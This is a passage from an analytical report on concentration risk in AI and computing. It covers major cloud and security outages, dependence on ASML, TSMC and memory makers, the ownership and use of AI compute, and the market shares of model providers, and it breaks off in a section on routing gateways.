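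| Incident | Original fault stopped | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 78 minutes | About 99% of machines back by ten days later |
| AWS, October 2025 | 2 hours 37 minutes | About 14.5 hours, longer for some databases |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | About 3 hours | 5 hours 46 minutes |

CrowdStrike sells a security program that runs on customers' computers and receives frequent updates describing new kinds of attack. On 19 July 2024, one of these updates made Windows machines crash. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to the update's format having 21 fields when the program supplied only 20 values. Earlier updates had accepted anything in the last field, so the program had never tried to read the missing value. The new update required it to check that field, and the program read past the end of its data. Because the program ran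 in the most privileged part of Windows, this error crashed the whole computer.

The faulty update was available from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Withdrawing it did not fix the machines that had already crashed, and many had to be repaired by hand. TechTarget reported halted airline services and disruption at health-care organisations and government agencies. Yet Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. A 1% share adds one point to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which has a maximum of 10,000. The impact was broad because organisations running critical services were disproportionately likely to use CrowdStrike's software. Those organisations controlled their own computers, but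 CrowdStrike sent this kind of update to all of them at once. It introduced staged rollouts for these updates only after the outage.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had built redundancy into the system that failed. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes three independent copies of a program that updated the network addresses of its DynamoDB database service in northern Virginia. On the night of 19 October 2025, one copy ran unusually slowly and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy was deleting outdated sets at the time, and it deleted that old set, which was now in use. This left DynamoDB without an address, and none of the copies could repair the record. Each copy had done roughly what its designers intended, but the way they interacted caused the failure.

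Engineers restored the addresses at 2:25 in the morning, but other AWS services that depended on DynamoDB still had problems. The system that starts new virtual machines had lost track of many of its physical servers, and it had so many to recover at once that its attempts timed out. The engineers had no established procedure for this. Virtual machines that were already running kept working, and customers who kept live copies of their databases in other regions could still use them. But some customers outside Virginia could not log in while the service there was down. heise online's *AWS Outage* reported that the messaging service Signal was down for hours.

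Cloudflare, which runs one of the large content delivery networks, traced its outage on 18 November 2025 to a change in database permissions (Cloudflare, 2025). Its system for detecting automated visitors used a machine-learning model, and a file listing the model's inputs went to every machine on the network every few minutes. The permissions change put duplicate entries in the file, which more than doubled the number of inputs. The software normally used about 60 inputs and crashed when the file exceeded its limit of 200. CyberInsider's *Cloudflare blames Bot Management system for yesterday's widespread outage* (2025) reported that the outage affected thousands of websites and services, including X.

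Most customers could not log in to the control panel during the failure, because the login page relied on another Cloudflare service that was also down. This blocked any outage plan that involved changing settings there. Cloudflare was running two versions of its software, and the fault affected both, though it did not crash the older one. Sites on the older version stayed up, but the model scored every visitor as a likely robot, so sites that blocked robots also turned people away.

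In both the CrowdStrike and Cloudflare failures, a single automatic update reached almost every machine within minutes, rather than removing what Baran called stations one by one. With more machines of the same kind, more would have failed. Sending the update to a few machines first would probably have exposed both faults with little damage. This is hardest to do with security updates, because attackers benefit from every hour of delay. ThousandEyes noted that Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December, less than three weeks later.

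### What predicts concentration

Economies of scale best explain all three histories, provided that they include the savings from pooling demand. They explain central stations, time-sharing and content delivery networks. They also explain why centralization paused in computing, when the microprocessor made small machines good value and the mainframe's advantage for everyday work shrank. The timing of such changes is harder to predict. Chicago's businesses were still installing generators by the hundred while generating their own power was becoming less economical, partly because buildings with boilers faced different costs from those without.

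The cost of the smallest useful unit is a limited guide to whether a technology concentrates or disperses. An expensive unit, such as a mainframe, seems to force people to share it. A cheap unit allows dispersal to begin, and personal computers and rooftop solar spread quickly once prices fell. But large suppliers gained ground in electricity, computing and email even though a Chicago department store could afford its own generator, a small firm could afford its own servers, and almost any computer can run a mail server.

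Much of that difference comes from how easy each system is to run. Mail servers and company computer rooms need ongoing skilled attention, as did steam-driven generators in basements. Platt describes Insull's companies offering to take away customers' old boilers and maintain the remaining machinery, so they evidently saw this work as a burden to customers. Rooftop panels need hardly any attention and have stayed with their owners. People also kept their personal computers but handed over the backups and shared files, which fits the same pattern.

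Shared standards have accompanied both concentration and dispersal. The rotary converter, which changed one form of current into another, helped to concentrate generation by letting a single large station supply equipment built for different systems. Common technical rules later allowed many companies to share a grid. Makers of compatible personal computers competed vigorously, but most of the machines ran Microsoft's operating system. Email and the web became concentrated even though their standards were open. Suppliers are easier to replace if customers and operators keep using shared standards, but those standards can also lead many separate devices to respond to a fault in the same way.

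These predictors leave out deliberate acts such as Insull's arrangement with General Electric and the chat operators' refusal to connect. They also come from only three histories, two of which overlap. They predict where customers will gather, which is only part of what makes a failure widespread. Spain's blackout and the CrowdStrike outage were both widespread, even though Spain's generators had many owners and CrowdStrike's customers ran their own machines.

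### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A kilowatt-hour from a basement generator did the same work as one from Insull's turbines, but a small model's answer may be worse than a frontier model's. A local supplier of AI therefore has to compete on quality as well as cost. A low price doesn't help it with tasks that only the best models can do, but the comparison with electricity is closer for tasks that many models do well enough.

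The ability to copy AI models works against concentration. Once a developer has paid to train an open-weight model, anyone can download it, so economies of scale in training don't force users to depend on the developer's computers. Software is a better precedent here than electricity, because turbines can't be copied this way, but the personal computer also shows that many people can end up with copies of the same software.

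The economics of running a model are much closer to Insull's. Someone chatting with a local model leaves the hardware idle while reading the answer. A data-centre chip can work on other people's requests in the meantime, and it can process many requests together while reading the model's weights from memory only once. Sharing therefore saves money even when everyone is busy at the same time, which was not true of the factory, the homes and the bakery. But some AI work can wait until night, unlike electric lighting, so the owner of a local machine can also fill its idle hours.

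AI could change the factor that best explains the return to the cloud. If AI agents could reliably install updates, check backups and repair servers, a small organisation could run its own systems without paying an expert. That would make dispersal more practical than it has been since the 1980s. But if most organisations used the same model for this work, a fault in it could disrupt many separate servers at once, much as CrowdStrike's update did.

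Electricity also concentrated under rules that AI mostly lacks. Insull publicly favoured monopoly in exchange for public control of prices, and electric utilities generally came to have a duty to serve everyone in their territory. Chicago's shopkeepers had reason to worry about blackouts and high bills, but their power company could not easily choose to cut them off. A provider of hosted models can usually choose its customers, change the product or withdraw it.

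## Who controls the chips and data centres

A provider of hosted models can also lose its own suppliers. Its data centres need electricity and chips, and some steps in the chip supply chain depend on very few companies.

### Lithography machines

Factories make the most advanced chips by printing patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that do this. According to the think tank MacroPolo, each machine costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build. ASML had capacity for about 65 of its standard EUV machines in 2026, planned to add 30% for 2027, and was looking into another 30% for 2028 (ASML, 2026), which would bring the total to about 110 a year. Even so, according to *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026), demand is likely to exceed supply in 2027 and 2028, and customers are already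 trying to secure orders for 2030.

ASML itself depends on sole suppliers. heise online's *Lithography systems* explains that ASML can raise production only gradually and relies heavily on companies such as Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for lasers. If a rival lithography company also bought its mirrors from Zeiss, the world would still depend on Zeiss.

If ASML closed tomorrow, the machines already in factories would keep printing chips for as long as engineers could find spare parts, so chip production would stop growing well before it started to fall.

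### Factories

Most companies that design AI chips have them made by TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer. Nearly the entire world supply passes through TSMC, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of all advanced chip manufacturing. TSMC also controls essentially all of the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. It is investing in factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany, but most of its facilities are still in Taiwan, where a war, a blockade or a large earthquake could stop them at the same time.

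MacroPolo lists Samsung as the only other company that can make chips at this level at scale. More recently, ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel is making processors in volume in Oregon on its own advanced process. But companies with about 10% of the capacity can't take over the work of one with 90%. Designers would also have to adapt their chips to a different factory's process, and Intel uses ASML's machines too.

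China offers the best evidence of how long it takes to replace this part of the chain. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and with its allies it also restricts exports of manufacturing equipment and memory. Huawei therefore makes its AI chips through a separate manufacturing chain. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips made up roughly 6% of the world total in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a collection of research last updated in November 2026, puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 7% of that of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. So after four years, a huge country with a strong electronics industry and a strong incentive to hurry has only a partial substitute. A country that could buy EUV machines would probably do better, but it would have to wait behind ASML's existing customers.

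Buyers would not notice a stoppage at TSMC immediately. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packages it about 8 weeks before. If processor manufacturing stopped but packaging continued, deliveries could go on for nearly four months. If an event in Taiwan stopped both, deliveries would stop after about two months.

### Memory

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. With three suppliers, a total loss of production seems less likely than in lithography or manufacturing, but if one stopped, the other two would have almost no spare capacity to replace its output. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes all three as effectively sold out, with the shortage expected to last through 2027. If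 each made a third of the supply, losing one would therefore cut the world's HBM by about a third.

AI companies have more room to increase their supply of processors than of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or advanced packaging. In 2025 the four largest US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging but only about 12% of its advanced processor output, according to Epoch AI. Much of the remaining processor output went into phones and personal computers. If processors ran short, AI companies could outbid phone makers for them, whereas for memory and packaging they would mostly be bidding against one another.

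The main bottleneck in chip production also keeps changing. Epoch AI identifies it as packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory after that. It expects advanced manufacturing to become a more serious constraint as new chips, such as Nvidia's Rubin, move to a newer process. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including ASML's EUV machines. That could ease the memory shortage but lengthen the queue for those machines.

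A government can also cut buyers off from a supplier that is working well, as happened with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of it to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new US controls effectively closed that market. The stockpile gave Chinese chip makers time, but they still needed a new supplier.

### Chip designers

More companies are designing AI chips, which is the clearest move towards dispersal in the physical chain. Nvidia still accounted for over 66% of AI computing power in use at the end of 2025, but Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei all have their own designs, as does Meta (Tom's Hardware, *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)*, 2026). Google's chips, called TPUs, are growing fastest in the latest figures. Broadcom, which supplies them to Google, doubled the computing power it shipped from its second to its third fiscal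 quarter of 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Its third-quarter shipments equalled about 2 million Nvidia H100 chips, the usual yardstick for AI computing power.

Having several chip designers to choose from protects buyers against some failures. If engineers found a serious flaw in Nvidia's latest chip, or Nvidia favoured other customers, a company whose software also ran on TPUs could move some of its work. But Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all depend on TSMC, so a fire or blockade there would interrupt supply from all four. Only Huawei, the fifth big designer, adds much independence at the factory level, and it was forced to do so by export controls rather than competition.

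### Who owns the computing power

Hyperscalers, the largest data-centre operators, own most AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies held just over 5%.

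Nobody publishes a register of AI chips, so these figures are estimates. Epoch AI infers how many chips suppliers sold from the revenue they report. To divide Nvidia's chips among customers, it uses Nvidia's statements that its top four or five customers bring in about half its data-centre revenue, along with analysts' estimates of how much each customer buys. It then checks whether the results are plausible given each company's equipment spending.

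Each step of the estimate could introduce error. For most of the chip sales ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the high end is about twice the low end. The unit of measurement is based on each chip's maximum speed on paper, which may not match its speed on real work. An earlier version of Epoch AI's ownership estimate put the five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%. Both versions show a rise, so the direction is more believable than the exact percentage.

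The figure for China leaves out smuggled chips and computers that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median would raise China's share from about 5% to more than 8%.

The ownership series stops at the end of 2025, and later evidence is mixed. Nvidia reported that customers other than hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026, which would lower the five companies' share. Google's rapidly growing supply of TPUs would raise it, unless outside customers buy many of them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that the AI developer Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. Klein (2026) argues in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that AI developers are becoming hyperscalers themselves.

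The Herfindahl-Hirschman index allows a comparison between the concentration of ownership and that of the earlier steps. Where some shares are unknown, the figures in the table are based on the most even split possible, so the true concentration is probably higher.

| Step | Largest supplier | Index, at least | Effective number of suppliers, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | 1 |
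| Advanced manufacturing | TSMC, about 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Chip design | Nvidia, over 66% | 4,400 | 2.3 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three makers, shares unknown | 3,300 | 3 |
| Ownership of AI computing power | Google, about 25% | 1,150 | 8.7 |

Ownership is the least concentrated step in the table, even though five companies hold 71%. It is also the step where a loss would affect people using AI soonest.

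### Who uses it

The company that owns a chip is not always the one that uses it. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud companies own virtually all of the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use to run some of the world's most widely used models. Google and Meta own enormous numbers of chips, but they also use them to recommend videos and choose advertisements, and Google rents many of its chips to other companies.

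Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively concluded that the five developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. More detailed estimates followed in September, in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026):

| Developer | Median estimate, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 |
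| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 |

These add up to about 6.1 million. Chip companies had sold around 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but some had not yet been installed. If installation took three months, about 16 million were running, and the five developers used 38% of them. If it took six months, about 12 million were running, and the five used 51%. Their share was therefore probably, but not certainly, less than half. Likely users of the rest include smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and systems for images, biology and robotics.

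Renting gives a developer some protection because it can use several providers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI, which mainly used Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, has also signed deals with Google and Amazon. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, and has agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. Neither developer would lose all its computing capacity if one provider failed. But both now have deals with Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, so Anthropic may not be an independent backup for OpenAI.

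Some of the companies that rent out chips also compete with their customers. Google and SpaceX develop their own models, and could keep the chips for themselves when a contract ends.

### Could two developers end up using most of it?

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI uses these rates to illustrate what could happen next. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their amount every year while the total triples. Their share is then multiplied by 4/3 each year:

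share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

The share doubles from 20% to 40% in about two and a half years and reaches 84% in five (roughly 80% in the original). The formula gives an impossible 112% in the sixth year, so the trend has to break before then.

The result depends heavily on how fast the world's total AI computing capacity grows. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the total has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the amount sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If sales kept growing at that rate, the total would eventually grow at the same rate.

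| Yearly growth of the world total | Top two's share after 2.5 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 32% | 52% |
| 3 times | 41% | 84% |
| 2.5 times | 65% | Impossible (over 100%) |

All three rows assume that the two developers keep quadrupling, which becomes harder as their share rises. At 20%, they can grow by renting chips that would otherwise go to others, but at 80% they can grow only about as fast as factories make chips. Epoch AI calculates that to keep quadrupling at that point, spending on AI chips and data centres would have to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. This would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. The memory shortage could slow the developers sooner, as could a loss of money from investors or customers.

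Other owners may also refuse to rent out their chips. Google uses about half of its AI computing power for its cloud business, and Meta has no cloud division. If Google kept the other half, Meta kept its roughly 10% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies kept their 5%, OpenAI and Anthropic could rent less than three-quarters of the world total, even if they outbid everyone else.

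Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the two developers to control most of the available computing power by 2028. According to Wallstreetcn's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司* ("By 2028, most of the world's AI computing power will belong to just two companies"), Patel forecasts that they will account for half of new capacity by the end of 2027, and that new chips will do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. Older chips would then quickly become a smaller share of total computing power. But a company that starts with 20% of the total and takes exactly half of each year's additions can approach 50% without ever passing it. For Patel's forecast to hold, the two developers must therefore either take more than half of the additions or get a disproportionate share of the best chips.

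If either developer held a large share of the world's computing power, one decision by that company, or a fault in software that it ran everywhere, could affect much more of the world's AI. The developer would not be a single point of failure in the physical sense, as long as the chips were in many buildings with different owners.

### Buildings and power

Losing one large data centre would make little difference to the world's total AI computing capacity. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 60 or so largest AI data centres, including some still under construction, have a combined capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of what the world has deployed. That is an average of less than half a percent each.

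Losing one location could severely affect an individual developer. At the end of 2025, Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana provided Anthropic with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 42% of the median estimate of Anthropic's total computing capacity. SpaceXAI's two Colossus sites around Memphis made up nearly 90% of its capacity. Anthropic has since rented capacity elsewhere, which should have reduced its exposure to a fire or flood in Indiana.

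To recover, a developer would need to find idle chips in another building. These were scarce in 2026, when the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30%. Installing new chips has become quicker. The cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to get delivered hardware working in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of the year. Those times don't include any wait for the chips to be delivered or for a building with enough power to be ready.

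Power can be harder to get than chips, and without enough of it from the grid, new chips sit in warehouses. AI data centres had a combined capacity of tens of gigawatts by late 2025, which Epoch AI compares to the peak electricity demand of New York State. The grid can also be a common cause of failure. Two data centres with different owners may use the same transmission lines, and an outage like Spain's in 2025 would leave both relying on batteries and generators.

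At a larger scale, the location of data centres matters more for who can control them than for their risk of physical damage. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI. The US government could issue an order covering every data centre in the country, while no single storm could hit them all.

### If the supply of chips stopped

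If every chip factory closed, the chips already in data centres would last for years. Epoch AI considers it likely that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service. Most of the installed computing power is new, because the stock has grown so quickly. As a rough calculation, suppose that computing power has tripled every year and that every chip lasts exactly five years. Two-thirds of the computing power is then less than a year old. If production stopped, only about 1% would be lost by the end of the first year, 11% by the end of the third, a third by the end of the fourth, and all of it by the end of the fifth. Real chips fail less predictably, but companies would have years to find another source before most of the existing capacity disappeared.

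Computing power would stop growing long before the existing chips wore out. Developers that had planned to quadruple their computing power would have to compete for a fixed amount, and higher prices could shut out small customers well within the chips' working life.

Local models depend on the same supply chain. Phones and personal computers use advanced processors from the same factories as AI chips, and their memory comes from the companies that make HBM. In 2025, AI companies' demand for memory raised memory prices for makers of phones, cars and games consoles. Laptops that already run a model would keep working through a chip shortage, but an organisation moving from a hosted model to its own hardware would have to compete with data centres for scarce supplies.

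## How much depends on a few model providers

A chip shortage would take months to reach most AI users, but a company that hosts a model can stop serving it within seconds. The number of people who would lose service depends on how many rely on the same company. Analysts measured this concentration in several ways in 2026, and their figures imply between about two and six effective providers.

### Revenue, customers and requests

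Anthropic's amended prospectus gives revenue of $16.956 billion for the third quarter of 2026, according to 孙's *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (2026) ("OpenAI's third-quarter revenue reportedly tops 67 billion yuan"). OpenAI told investors that it took in $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) ("OpenAI's quarterly revenue reaches $10 billion for the first time") points out that Anthropic counts the sales its cloud partners make, while OpenAI counts only its own share of sales in some of these channels, so the two figures are not quite comparable.

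Anthropic and OpenAI took 89% of AI start-ups' revenue in May 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*. Dividing that 89% in proportion to their third-quarter revenue gives Anthropic 56% and OpenAI 33%, for a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 4,200. The difference in accounting hardly matters, because an even split would still give 3,960. Leaving out Google, which is not a start-up, matters more. If Google sold as much as OpenAI (a hypothetical figure), the index would fall to about 3,000. Revenue also doesn't reflect most of the people who use these models, since only about 8.5% of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users in October paid.

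Another approach is to count paying customers. Ramp, a corporate card and payment software company, tracks which AI companies its business customers pay. Ramp's economist Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 44.8% of them paid Anthropic in October, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI. Many paid more than one, so these are not market shares. Dividing each figure by the total of the three gives 49%, 44% and 7%, for a concentration index of about 4,400. Including Google and smaller providers would lower the index. The Decoder notes that Ramp's data show who pays but not how much, and that Ramp's customers are mostly American.

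The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers at some of the world's largest companies. They expected 53% of their 2026 spending on models to go to OpenAI and 18% each to Anthropic and Google, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. Those shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, of about 3,500. The forecast fits poorly with Anthropic's much larger revenue later in the year, perhaps because the biggest companies buy differently from the technology firms that spend most heavily on AI.

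The last measure is how much people use each company's models. OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models through one account, publishes each company's share of requests. In the week beginning 19 October 2026, DeepSeek had 26.5%, the next company 20.1%, OpenAI 18.5%, Z.ai 10.7% and Anthropic 5.5%.

| Measure, 2026 | Index | Effective number of providers |
|---|---|---|
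| Businesses paying, three named providers | 4,400 | 2.3 |
| Revenue of AI start-ups | 4,200 | 2.4 |
| Large companies' expected spending | 3,500 | 2.9 |
| Requests on OpenRouter | 1,630 | 6.1 |

By the US authorities' thresholds, the first three markets are highly concentrated and the last only moderately so.

OpenRouter's figures are a poor guide to the whole market. Its users handled 210 trillion tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) in the week to 22 November, an average of 30 trillion a day, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single hosting company, Fireworks, was already processing over 40 trillion a day in August, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. OpenRouter's users have also chosen a service designed for comparing models, so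 they probably spread their work across models more than most people do.

Cheap and expensive work also go to different companies. Despite its small share of requests, Anthropic received more spending on OpenRouter than Google until 30 November, when Google took its first lead of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). Among Ramp's customers, Anthropic's and OpenAI's most capable models accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, up slightly from September. So the market looks dispersed for high-volume, low-cost tasks and close to a duopoly for costly ones.

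OpenRouter's shares also measure something different from the others. They credit each request to the company that developed the model. DeepSeek is one of the leading developers of open-weight models, which many companies can host, so its 26.5% is a better guide to how many users would share a flaw in its models than to how many users it could cut off.

None of the four measures shows how much harm a stoppage would do. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses account for 80% of what Ramp's customers spend on OpenAI and Anthropic, and that engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. The median business spends about $16 per employee a month. The revenue index therefore mostly reflects how much programmers at technology companies depend on these models, and many of them could wait a few hours for a repair. A clinic that spends $50 a month on a model to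 sort urgent messages would barely affect the index but might be unable to wait. Customer-service teams, which have callers waiting, increased their share of the spending assigned to departments from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October.

### Why the leader keeps changing

The leading provider has changed repeatedly, but the market has not become much less concentrated. Anthropic passed OpenAI among Ramp's customers in April 2026, by 34.4% to 32.3%. Both had grown by October. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI's quarterly revenue rose by nearly half after aggressive price cuts and competitive new models.

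The same thing happened on OpenRouter. An older OpenRouter ranking, apparently from 2025, has xAI first with 28.6% of tokens and DeepSeek with 5.4%. The index for that ranking is about 1,570, almost the same as the 1,630 for October 2026, when DeepSeek led. The older ranking counts tokens and the later one counts requests, so the similarity may be partly coincidence, but the change of leader did little to spread usage more evenly.

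In a fast-growing market, a provider can lose its lead without losing customers. *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) is a survey of 150 technical leaders by Menlo Ventures, which had an interest in the result as an investor in Anthropic. The survey put OpenAI's share of business use at 50% at the end of 2023 and 25% by mid-2025, behind Anthropic's 32%. Yet only 11% of teams had changed provider in the previous year. Business spending on models had grown from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in about six months. A provider that started with half of the $3.5 billion and kept all of it, but won no new business, would have ended with a 21% share, even though its existing customers depended on it as much as before.

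New models also come out often enough to keep changing the order of the leading providers. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic together have released one every 51 days on average since agents became reliable. But few companies can afford the computing power needed to train and serve the best models. SpaceXAI, which gained 2.2 percentage points among Ramp's customers in October alone, was already one of the five developers with the most computing power. Kharazian expects a three-way race. If three providers shared the market equally, the effective number of providers would rise from 2.3 to 3, which would help, but a failure at any one of them would still affect a third of the market.

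### Switching and second suppliers

Anthropic's contracts let customers leave at any time, while its own payments for computing are fixed, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. The technical obstacles to leaving may be greater. PitchBook (2026), which researches companies for investors, argues that firms have built Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, so deeply into their systems for testing and releasing software that switching models would not remove it.

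Estimates of how often customers switch depend on what counts as switching. Tunguz (2025) analysed OpenRouter's 2025 data and found that most models lost 60–70% of their users within a month. That is far higher than Menlo's 11%, but it includes people who try a new model for an afternoon and drop it, as well as people who move to a newer model from the same company. In Menlo's survey, 66% of teams had upgraded to a newer model from their existing provider. Developers evidently change models often, but they seem to change the company that an established product depends on much less often.

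Using several providers at once has become common. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, 81% of the chief information officers used three or more families of models, up from 68% a year earlier. The survey counted models in testing as well as in production, so it doesn't show how many companies have a backup ready. A company running everything on one model while trying out two others would be among the 81%.

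Ramp's data suggest that many smaller businesses also have a second supplier. In *Anthropic's breakout month*, from early 2026, Kharazian reported that 16% of businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 8% a year before. Kharazian's two possible explanations were that different teams prefer different tools, or that businesses were trying Anthropic before settling on one supplier. In the second case the overlap would eventually shrink, but the October figures imply that it has grown. In October, 44.8% and 40.6% of businesses paid the two companies, and 56.8% paid for any AI. At least 44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8 = 28.6% must therefore have paid both, which is about half of the businesses paying for AI.

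A second provider only works as a backup, though, if teams can switch to it. Suppose the engineers use one provider and the sales team another, and each provider is down 1% of the time, independently. One team or the other would have no AI about 2% of the time, twice as often as if they shared a provider. Both teams would rarely lose it at once, so the business would have fewer complete stoppages but more partial ones. To have a real backup, each team would need an account with the other provider, instructions and software that work with its model, and some practice in switching.

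A backup provider that works for one customer may not work if everyone switches to it at once. In December 2025, Anthropic had an estimated 68% as much computing power as OpenAI. If Anthropic stopped operating and all its work moved to OpenAI, OpenAI would need roughly two-thirds more capacity. It could divert chips from research, and some customers would go elsewhere, but many others would probably face queues or usage limits.

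Customers' freedom to leave also creates a financial risk for those who stay. According to Kharazian, the 1% of businesses that bring in most of the two leaders' revenue are largely technology, finance and technical-services companies with venture capital funding. A fall in that funding would cut both providers' income at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Neither company seems close to failing. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, and OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion despite a third-quarter operating loss of $10.9 billion. But their bankruptcy risks may not be independent, so keeping one provider as insurance against the other's failure may protect a customer less than it appears to.

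### Dependence that the figures miss

Many organisations use these providers' models without paying them directly. Rework, a business-software company, gives the example of Salesforce, whose customer-management software is common in sales departments. Businesses that use Salesforce's AI features depend on Anthropic, whether or not they consider themselves Anthropic's customers. Amazon also sells access to Anthropic's Claude models through its cloud (Fortune, 2026). A business might have separate contracts with Anthropic, Salesforce and Amazon but rely on Anthropic's models for all three.

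Payment data would normally record only the company on the invoice, not a model provider behind it, so Ramp's 44.8% probably understates how many businesses depend on Anthropic, by an unknown amount. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares several estimates, including a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular AI use at their organisation. In Ramp's data, 55.9% of businesses paid for AI in September. Free tools and AI bundled into other software could explain part of the difference. The samples could also explain part of it, since McKinsey's respondents came from 97 countries and more than a third worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

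Buying the same model through two channels can still be useful. If Anthropic's own login system failed, a customer with access through Amazon might be able to keep using the model. The second channel would not help if the model itself had a fault, or if a government ordered Anthropic to withdraw it everywhere.

Model providers also depend on their own suppliers. Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion over a decade on chips and cloud services from Amazon, which also resells Anthropic's models and owns shares in the company. Anthropic also pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports, citing SpaceX's prospectus, that the agreement runs to May 2029 but either side can cancel it with 90 days' notice. Anthropic may not be able to replace that capacity in 90 days while chips are scarce. The contract could affect how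 much capacity is available to a business that uses Claude through Salesforce, but that business is unlikely to know about it.

### Gateways between providers

Some companies protect themselves with a gateway, which can redirect requests to another provider if the usual one fails. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates OpenRouter's annualised revenue at $140 million in July 2026. It distinguishes marketplaces like OpenRouter from public gateways and from software that companies run inside their own networks. Stripe and Ramp both launched routing services in August, according to PYMNTS's *Stripe and Ramp Are Betting on AI Traffic Controllers* (2026). Ramp therefore gains when businesses use several models, so its figures come from an interested party.

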